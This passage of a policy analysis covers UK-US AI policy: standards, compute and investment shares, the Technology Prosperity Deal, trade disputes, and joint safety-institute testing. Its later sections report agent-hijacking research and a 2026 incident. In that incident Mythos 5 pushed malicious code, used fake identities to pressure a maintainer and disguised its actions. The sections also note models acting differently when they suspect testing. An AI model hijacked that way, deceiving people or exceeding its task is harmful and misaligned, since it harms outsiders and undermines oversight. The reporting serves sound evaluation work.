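Technical standards are the most promising place to start. Burnham has promised that AISI will publish proposals for new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Enikos reports that agreement on standards will be Britain's first task as president. The ministers in North Carolina had already accepted standards as one of their six themes. The Carolina Principles also allow for new rules where a technology raises new issues, and Britain could argue that AI systems able to build their successors raise such issues.

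Standards are also the area where the allies' ambitions conflict most directly. Britain wants AISI's methods adopted worldwide, while Lutnick wants American standards to dominate. China prefers to work through the United Nations. If AISI and its American counterpart wrote a standard together, each government could claim part of the credit, and Burnham would have something more definite than four guardrails to present in Manchester. If the two bodies publish rival standards, developers will probably follow the one their own government prefers, and for most frontier models that is the US government.

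## Money, computing power and trade

Britain relies on expertise to influence AI rules because it owns little of the AI industry. Chips, investment and models are easier to count than influence, but counting them requires deciding which country to attribute them to.

### Computing power

Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in manufacturing, so customs records can show where they go next. Epoch AI, a research group that studies these records, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising. Epoch's figure for the first half of 2026 is 78%, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026).

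Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Smuggling could also inflate the figures for countries that chips only pass through, but is unlikely to hide a large share held by allies.

In an earlier count, in May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of known clusters, which are groups of chips that work together. China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had become marginal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also describes Britain as marginal. Its data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, however, so one unreported site could greatly change a small country's share. The figures show that the allies are far behind the United States, but they are not reliable enough to rank Britain, France,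 Canada, Japan and South Korea against each other.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic. South Korea had no publicly known major site. Epoch's list includes plans for a three-gigawatt site in South Korea and a one-gigawatt campus in France, both for 2028, but Phillips-Robins et al. expect projects like the French one to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier.

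Britain looks much stronger when measured by its number of data centres. *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026) ranks it second to the United States, which has 5,427 according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These counts include small server halls and huge AI campuses alike, and many of the buildings are used for ordinary work such as storing company records. Illingworth also found that Britain owns none of the 100 most used consumer AI tools, although that ranking excludes business software.

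### Investment and models

American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. In 2024, according to the previous edition, the United States attracted about $109 billion, compared with $4.5 billion for Britain, $2.9 billion for Canada, $2.6 billion for France, $1.3 billion for South Korea and $0.9 billion for Japan.

These figures mainly cover investment in young companies. They leave out what large companies spend from their own funds, so a Microsoft data centre in Britain does not add to the British total. Much of the American lead comes from a few very large funding rounds for companies such as OpenAI.

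The count of notable models has a different weakness, which is that it may credit one country with work done in another. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, reports the index's totals for 2025 as 50 for the United States, 31 for China, five for South Korea, and one each for Britain, France and Canada. Google alone had 12. Researchers in London worked on some of Google's models, so Britain's total of one suggests that the index credited most of that work to the United States. Dror Poleg's data dashboard instead splits each model linked to several countries equally among them. Even with this method, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in its data.

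| Country | Computing power | Private investment in 2024 | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of the world total delivered since 2022 | $109 billion | 50 |
| Britain | Marginal among known clusters in 2025 | $4.5 billion | 1 |
| France | Marginal among known clusters in 2025 | $2.6 billion | 1 |
| Canada | Part of the 18% outside the United States and China | $2.9 billion | 1 |
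| Japan | Marginal among known clusters in 2025 | $0.9 billion | Not listed |
| South Korea | No major site publicly known in June 2026 | $1.3 billion | 5 |

Allied governments are trying to make up some of the difference with public money. Canada announced a C$2 billion plan for sovereign computing power in 2024, and Japan promised at least ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by 2030. South Korea is paying domestic teams to build national models, which may help explain its five entries. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 44 countries now have state-backed supercomputing clusters.

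Britain has spent more on public AI contracts than Germany or France. Stanford HAI counts $1.6 billion of British contracts from 2013 to 2024, against $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. More than a quarter of the British total came in 2024. Because the comparison covers only contracts, it may miss French grants and state investments. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, with funding of up to £500 million, is small beside total private AI investment in the United States.

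### Whose data centre is it?

In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a computing project with Microsoft and the London-based company Nscale. The machines would have stood in Britain and used British electricity, so a count of computing power by location would have credited them to Britain. A count by operator might have done the same, since Nscale is British. But Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and OpenAI was to be a main customer. If Microsoft had owned some of the machines, a count by owner would have credited those to the United States.

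Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities of a country's companies from the activities on its territory. They record nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies based in Switzerland but only one for Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four for its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link proves that a government has control.

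Allies look more dependent when computing power is counted by owner than when it is counted by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. Neither measure is enough to establish who benefits. Epoch notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and a cloud company can rent a machine in Wales to a customer in Texas.

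The British and American governments each have some control over such a site. British authorities decide on planning permission and grid connections, tax the business and enforce British law there. The US government can restrict the sale of replacement chips and give orders to an American owner. Hosting the machines therefore gives Britain some bargaining power, but it gives AISI no right to test an American model that runs on them.

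The United States also depends on its allies. The Republic of Agora (2025) lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the places that control essential steps in making chips. Britain's best-known equivalent is Arm, whose processor designs Nvidia uses alongside its AI chips. Arm has its headquarters in Cambridge, but SoftBank of Japan owns most of it, so Britain has the same problem of deciding which companies count as British.

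### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The American and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. It covers AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

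Microsoft promised £22 billion over four years and Google £5 billion over two. Google's figure included research and engineering, some of it at Google DeepMind, so the company would probably have spent part of the money anyway. Nvidia planned to supply 120,000 advanced chips, its largest deployment in Europe. The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge* gives a much larger total because it counts investment in both directions and in industries other than AI.

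The deal did not require any of this investment. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) notes that neither government had to change its laws or provide primary funding, and that the investments were separate company pledges. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* states that it creates no binding obligations. Either government can leave by giving notice.

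*The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an assessment by the transatlantic business group BritishAmerican Business, counts 27 commitments in the deal. Only one concerns AISI and CAISI, which are to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by working on measurement and standards, improving their understanding of what advanced models can do, and exchanging staff. These are all forms of knowledge sharing. The deal contains no right to test unreleased models and no plan to delay dangerous ones, and unlike the 2024 memorandum, it does not promise a joint test.

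The word "safety" appears only in the chapter on nuclear energy, not in the one on AI. In *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the White House said the change "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. That description is fair but incomplete. The clause gave their cooperation the support of a president who disliked much of what his predecessor had called AI safety, and placed their work under the heading "Accelerating AI Innovation".

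The deal tied this work to trade because it was to take effect alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement that the governments had outlined in May 2025. A dispute about food or taxes could therefore delay the promised work on AI testing. The practical risk was limited because the new text did not change existing agreements, so AISI and CAISI could continue to work together under their 2024 memorandum.

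On 1 December 2025, the British government reported that talks in November had covered tariffs, digital matters and services, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Trade* (2025). Two weeks later, the New York Times reported that the United States had suspended its technology deal with Britain. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) reports that American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that British officials confirmed the pause and attributed it to American demands for concessions outside technology.

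None of the reported complaints concerned AISI or its tests. In City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, one British official called the suspension "hardball negotiating", and the terms of the deal seem to fit that description. Washington held back something Britain wanted in order to win concessions elsewhere, as the theory of chokepoints predicts. But holding back a broad political agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than refusing to let British testers see a model would be.

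By October 2026 the deal was only partly back in negotiation. Kirkwood cites a Financial Times report that talks restarted in February, but the governments had still not agreed on the tax and online safety. Companies had also abandoned some promised investments, and Kirkwood cites a Guardian report on OpenAI's withdrawal in April 2026. Public opposition to data centres could threaten other investments.

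Meanwhile, Britain was looking for other partners. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, proposed a technology partnership with the EU along the lines of the American deal (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). This suggests that he still valued that kind of agreement, even though the American one had been suspended. By September an American trade envoy was accusing London of choosing "Brussels over America" (Euronews, 2026, *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'*).

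### Customers, partners and competitors

On 13 January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration announced an AI chip export rule that divided countries into three tiers. Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan the same day.

The top tier of the American rule consisted of 18 allies and partners, including Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Norway, which could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries were in the middle tier and faced limits on how many chips they could import. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the lowest tier. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for companies from top-tier countries.

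The US AI diffusion rule favoured the United States over even its most trusted allies. A large American cloud company seeking general permission to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. The rule also divided the EU, with ten members in the top tier and 17, including Poland, in the middle one.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That week, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States according to Epoch's database. The United Arab Emirates had been in the middle tier. Britain,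 which had been in the top tier, lost an advantage over other buyers that it had held for four months.

America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, called for exporting the full American "stack" of chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that they might otherwise turn to rivals. An executive order then created an export programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages and the government helps with diplomacy and finance. In these documents allies are mainly customers, but they are also expected to help enforce controls against China. The action plan proposed using tariffs and American export law against allies that sold China what American companies could not.

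Britain's action plan treats allies more often as partners. It divides computing power into three kinds: sovereign, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic, which private companies own in Britain; and international, which researchers can use through agreements with friendly countries. But it also describes competition for people and companies. It proposes a team to recruit a small number of elite researchers from abroad, and a unit to give Britain a stake in frontier AI.

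That mixture suits Britain's strengths. The Aspen Institute's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* summarises discussions among more than 50 American and British policy figures in October 2024. It concludes that Britain cannot compete with the United States or China in developing AI but excels in talent and in bringing others together.

Britain has since moved a little closer to self-reliance. In June 2026 it announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, the same month Washington restricted foreign use of Anthropic's newest models. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) argued that Britain could not rely on allies and should build more of the technology itself. But *UK's AI sovereignty pitch* (Yu, 2026) describes Britain's approach as doing research at home and expanding production with Taiwan, so sovereignty here seems to mean having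 a choice of suppliers more than doing without them.

| Policy | Main role of allies | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| US chip rule, January 2025 | Trusted buyers | Enforcers of American security rules |
| US AI Action Plan and export programme, July 2025 | Customers | Partners against China, with penalties for selling what American firms cannot |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Research partners | Competitors for talent and investment |
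| Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Joint exporters | Partners in research and standards |

The American and British plans are compatible in many places. If Britain wants data centres and American companies want foreign customers, both can gain from building them in Britain. The plans conflict over who should own the data centres and over any British law that would make American products more expensive to sell.

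### The missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The party won in July 2024, but Britain still had no such law in November 2026.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government said it was still committed to legislation and was refining its proposals. Kyle, then technology secretary, later wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, the subject of a fierce dispute between AI companies and British artists.

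The bill was delayed, and the Guardian's report, which relies on anonymous sources, is direct evidence of an industrial motive. It describes ministers trying to avoid American displeasure rather than giving in to an American demand. The government had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 and missed that date before Trump took office, so his return cannot explain the whole delay. Britain refused to sign in Paris and renamed AISI in the same month as the report. Both decisions fit the industrial explanation, but they add little evidence beyond their timing.

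Supporters of light regulation can also cite the Technology Prosperity Deal, in which the US and UK governments promised to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape British law for years. But the promise has no legal force, and a government could reasonably call a narrow safety law "pro-innovation" if it made customers more willing to trust AI.

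Foreign investment was the interest at stake in the delay. The interests of British developers alone would not explain it, because few of the companies that the law was meant to cover are British. A country without frontier companies of its own can therefore still have an industrial reason not to regulate such companies.

### Lobbying

Kirkwood reports that critics accused Starmer's government of giving priority to the views of large technology companies and of weakening regulators to appear friendly to business. The criticism arose partly from an analysis of ministers' meetings and partly from the departure of the competition regulator's chair in January 2025 after ministers intervened. Ministers replaced him, at first temporarily, with a former head of Amazon's British business and said they wanted regulators to do more for growth.

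This is good evidence of access and of a change in competition policy. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because officials who write AI rules need to meet the companies that build AI, and a list of meetings does not show what anyone asked for or received.

Companies' public requests are more informative. In March 2025, when the White House asked for suggestions for its action plan, OpenAI proposed promoting exports of American AI to friendly countries. The plan, published four months later, did so. OpenAI got something it wanted, but it may not have changed the administration's mind, since Trump already favoured exports and light regulation. Industry has also become more prominent in public debate. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at legislative hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while academics' share fell to 15%.

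PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats told Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies. He had previously indicated support for stronger regulation. The diplomats' message shows that they expected Washington to care about his policy, but not that he gave up any particular safety measure. By November he was asking for independent checks on the same companies.

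### Trade pressure

The evidence of American trade pressure is much stronger because the American government has applied that pressure in public. Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies to companies that earn more than £500 million a year from these services worldwide, with more than £25 million of that from British users. The tax raises about £800 million a year.

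In May 2025, *U.S.-UK Reach Historic Trade Deal*, a fact sheet from the US Trade Representative's office, called the tax "discriminatory" and said Britain should remove it promptly. Britain says the tax corrects a mismatch between where companies create value and where they pay tax.

In April 2026, Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" over its digital services tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June he extended the threat to any country with such a tax (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*). His administration insisted in August that the threat was "not a bluff". *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) describes Britain's response as a concession. Politico, which Kirkwood cites, gave a milder account, in which Britain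 would keep the tax until an international arrangement could replace it.

Online safety law is closer to AI safety. Britain's Online Safety Act requires internet services to deal with illegal content and protect children, and it covers some AI chatbots. American officials say such laws threaten free speech and unfairly burden American companies. The Geopolitics reported in 2025 that Washington wanted Britain to weaken the protections as part of a trade agreement, although Britain denied that free speech was a subject of the talks. British ministers said in December 2025 that they would not trade away digital rules or taxes.

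Both the tax and the Act are still in force. Kirkwood reports that Starmer's government almost cut the tax in return for lower tariffs, which suggests that the pressure nearly worked. It is reasonable to infer that such pressure also affects AI safety. A White House memorandum of February 2025 threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that discriminate against American companies. A British law on frontier models would mainly affect American developers, even if it treated every company alike, so ministers have good reason to expect a complaint of discrimination.

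In Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), a group of civil society organisations urged Burnham to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. The extension would raise money from companies whose cooperation AISI needs, but it would not make their models safer. If the American government wanted to withhold something in return, it might choose access to those models.

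### A market for safety

Britain also has an industrial reason to want more AI safety work, because its firms sell AI assurance, the checking and certifying of AI systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that this industry could be worth almost £20 billion a year by 2030 with "the right interventions". British firms could profit if rules or customer demand made independent checks normal.

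The estimate is more a hope than a forecast, because the industry would have to grow by roughly 65% a year from its 2024 level of just over £1 billion to reach it. The phrase about interventions also makes the prediction hard to disprove, because if growth falls short, the forecaster could say that ministers intervened too little. The government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is worth £11 million, about a hundredth of the hardware plan, which suggests that ministers expect much more from chips than from assurance.

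Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help the industry grow. It could develop Inspect into a common standard, set requirements for testing AI in essential services, and let the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. British firms would have an advantage because local staff already know the software. Some of the most sensitive work would go to domestic firms anyway, an arrangement Cavanaugh and Camilleri call "sovereign assurance". They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen AISI's mandate.

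There is no good evidence yet that the hope of sales has changed what AISI tests. If it does, AISI will probably favour problems that a firm can measure for a paying customer. A bank may buy a check on whether its chatbot leaks account details, but it has less reason to pay for research on whether a future model could escape human control, so public money would still have to cover that work. Assurance firms also depend for business on the companies they examine, which gives them a reason to be lenient unless a regulator or an insurer chooses the tester.

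## What the safety institutes have done together

AISI depends on developers as much as the private firms that sell assurance do, because developers decide when testers see a model and for how long. In late 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each let AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, examine a model before release. The two institutes published their results together.

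### Two joint tests in 2024

The US institute had a smaller part in an earlier test. Before Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, AISI tested a near-final version alone and shared its results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, suggests that Anthropic may have given AISI only shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more.

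Anthropic released an upgraded version of Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and this time both institutes tested it beforehand, as Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms. OpenAI's o1 followed on 5 December. In each case the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before release, then published them four weeks after release for Sonnet and 13 days after for o1.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes each ran their own tests, and the two teams helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. Calling the testing "joint" slightly overstates how closely they worked. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word in inverted commas and described the testing as parallel.

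To test cyber skills, both institutes gave models challenges that required finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The model proposes a command, the testers' program runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. The US institute used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions, and the UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Anyone can check a result on public challenges, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Private challenges avoid that problem but require outsiders to trust the tester. The two sets together are therefore better evidence than either alone.

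| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges | American | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" cyber challenges | British | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | American | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | British | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | British | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

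Neither model was far ahead of its predecessors, although o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved. In biology, the American testers found that Sonnet usually did much worse than human experts on research questions, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. UK AISI withheld its own biology findings. Both institutes also tried to get round Sonnet's safeguards and regularly succeeded, but they did not report a safeguards test for o1. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that ideas of what counts as a harmful request vary between jurisdictions, including between the US and the UK.

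The scores are less precise than they look. AISI's figure for o1 on apprentice challenges is 46% in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) but 36% in the institutes' web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. At 46%, o1 matches the best older model, but at 36% it is well behind.

Results also shifted between the two exercises. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the American machine-learning test in November, but a month later, when it was one of the models compared with o1, the best of those models scored 49%. On the British apprentice challenges, the best score among the older models rose from 36% to 46%. Either the institutes left some models out of some tests, or a change in set-up or chance moved the scores by about as much as the gaps between models. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. On the American cyber challenges, o1 succeeded on 45% when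 testers counted any success in ten tries, and on 35% when they averaged single tries.

The institutes got access to both models late in development, for what they called a "limited period" of unspecified length. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. It also often mishandled software tools, so the testers had to adapt their own programs to help it recover from errors. They expected users to find more ways to improve both models' performance, and thought longer tests with more resources would give firmer conclusions.

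In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. Their web summaries of the two tests do not mention any changes that Anthropic or OpenAI made as a result. The tests are good evidence that the institutes shared knowledge and had access to unreleased models, but not that they influenced the models.

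### Joint work and fixes since 2025

Three days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the American institute published research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. British testers helped devise new attacks against the upgraded Sonnet. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time in simulated tasks, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. A developer who tested only with existing attacks would have thought its agent much safer than it was.

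Joint access continued under the new administration. Anthropic reported that both institutes had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and Claude Opus 4, released in May. It described these tests only briefly in its own documents on the models, so outsiders learned much less about them than about the 2024 tests.

The best evidence that testing changed products comes from the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic each published in September 2025 of their work with the two institutes. CAISI found weaknesses that could have let an attacker take control of a session in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's protections against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to engineering changes. Anthropic said the institutes exposed a flaw serious enough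 that the company restructured its safeguards instead of correcting individual failures.

Developers choose which fixes to publicise, and publicising them builds a reputation for openness. But OpenAI had little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product, so these accounts are more convincing than a general statement that testing was valuable. They also show that the institutes can help a developer without publishing a joint report, since much of the benefit came from private exchanges over several months.

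AISI and CAISI were still working together a year into the second Trump administration. In 2026 researchers from both institutes contributed to a study of a public competition to hijack AI agents. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once.

UK AISI has done much of its other recent testing directly with developers. *Investigating models for misalignment* describes its tests of three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI later tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research if a company used them to conduct it.

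The two institutes do not always get access to the same models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 after sending it only to American testers, while AISI tested OpenAI's Astra.

### What shared software does

AISI released Inspect to the public in May 2024. A test written in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works through them, and a scorer that marks the answers. Another institute can use the same tasks and scorer on a different model, or rerun the whole test unchanged to check whether it gets the same result. Inspect also records each step, so a tester in Washington can see where a model failed in a test run in London.

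The American institute used Inspect when it tested o1. It adapted the public cyber challenges that Stanford researchers had assembled so they would run on Inspect's agents, and it corrected some bugs. Because anyone can use Inspect without permission, a diplomatic quarrel would not stop CAISI from using it.

Tools have also moved from the United States to Britain. When Britain's AISI investigated a testing incident in 2026, it used its own version of Petri, a tool that lets one AI model examine another in simulated situations. The American company Anthropic had built Petri on top of Inspect, a British government tool.

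Institutes that use the same software can still produce scores that aren't comparable, because they can run the same test with different time limits, prompts or numbers of attempts. Shared software can also spread a mistake. If every institute uses a scorer that cannot detect a certain kind of failure, a poor result will look reliable because they all agree on it. Inspect also does not give anyone access to a closed model.

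### The international network

The network that governments had agreed at Seoul to create began with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. When it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a trial exercise using Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The exercise tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a given text.

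Singapore led a larger exercise in February 2025, in which members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to defeat the safeguards. People and an AI model then judged the tested models' answers.

Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the size of the difference depended on the kind of harm. The AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human judges. The network concluded that testers needed translations suited to the local culture and clearer instructions for human judges. Wider cooperation has an advantage over British or American testing alone because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Kiswahili, and Kenyan testers are more likely to notice that failure, or a translation that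 makes no sense.

In July 2025 members moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyber-attacks. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models. This was sensible because scores can vary widely with the settings, and it also avoided an argument between governments about whose companies had done badly.

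The United States helped lead the first exercise, but the network's papers on the language and agent exercises name all nine other founding members as participants and not the United States. The American institute was waiting for a new mandate for much of the first half of 2025, so its absence may not reflect hostility. The other members were able to continue without the country that builds most frontier models, at least on methods.

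In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, a leadership role that required no concessions from the other members. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as AISI and CAISI had done earlier that year. The change probably made it easier for the American centre to remain a member. In January 2026 the network published its papers on the language and agent exercises, so that testers outside the network could use the methods.

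The exercises show that allies with little computing power can contribute to testing. But the network has no right to access unreleased models, so Kenya may learn from Britain how to test an agent and still have to wait to use those skills until an American company releases one.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure their full abilities. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that models had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

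In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer of the project, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found that no harm resulted, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI accepted part of the blame because it had not built real-time monitoring for the exercise, told the models to avoid deceiving outsiders, or reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. This does not fully explain its conduct,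 because it behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely and said it looked forward to working with AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It did not attack the British testers, and it was not in a strong position to complain, because it had reported three other incidents five days before AISI's disclosure. In those incidents, Claude models got into real systems after a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

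AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately, discussing their findings as they worked, and both published their conclusions on 23 October. A few researchers on each side could read the complete test records, and a larger group could read versions without sensitive details. AISI was also giving the records to METR, an independent evaluator, for a third review.

The British investigators wanted to know how far Mythos 5 had acted on the belief that its target was part of the exercise. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet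 access, and separately asked it what it thought of the attack.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it still carried out the attack in every sample with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they compared showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, though the size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this without details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

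Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs. Both investigations found it the most aggressive of the models tested, but they differed over why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5 in this experiment, but thought this might be partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

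A customer deciding whether to let Opus 5.5 work unsupervised would want to know which explanation is right. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that its training improved, and AISI has a reason to emphasize the model's faults, since this draws attention away from AISI's own. Both accounts together are therefore more useful than either alone, which is a strong practical argument for letting an ally's agency test American products.

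The investigation also required unusually deep access. AISI's researchers could read the full written reasoning of every model they analysed, including OpenAI's, and run the models without cyber filters. In June 2024, an outside observer could still reasonably doubt whether AISI had seen much more than an ordinary user would. Anthropic kept cooperating on the investigation even while it left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1.

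UK AISI lost some of its reputation for care because of the episode. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in cyber tests, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes extensive work on monitoring and on isolating the models. These precautions may make some tests less realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access. The episode also harmed Anthropic through a public finding that its model had tried to deceive real people. At the end of August, the company reported changes of its own, including to its practices for outside evaluators.

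AISI published its account within a week and did not play down the incident the way Macmillan had played down the Windscale fire. But it could hardly have kept the incident secret, because it had to warn GitHub, the American company that hosts the software project, and the users whom the model had contacted. A finding that embarrassed only Anthropic, and that no outsider could have discovered, would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

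The public cooperation after the incident was mainly between a British agency and American companies. AISI's August account lists GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR as partners in the response, but not CAISI, though the two governments may well have talked privately. A month later the White House made its request about British testers, citing security. The incident would have made that reason easier to believe, but the timing alone does not show that it prompted the request.

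### Counting the results

AISI and CAISI may have done more together than the public record shows. This table omits models that only one of them tested, but its last column includes changes that followed from either institute's separate work.

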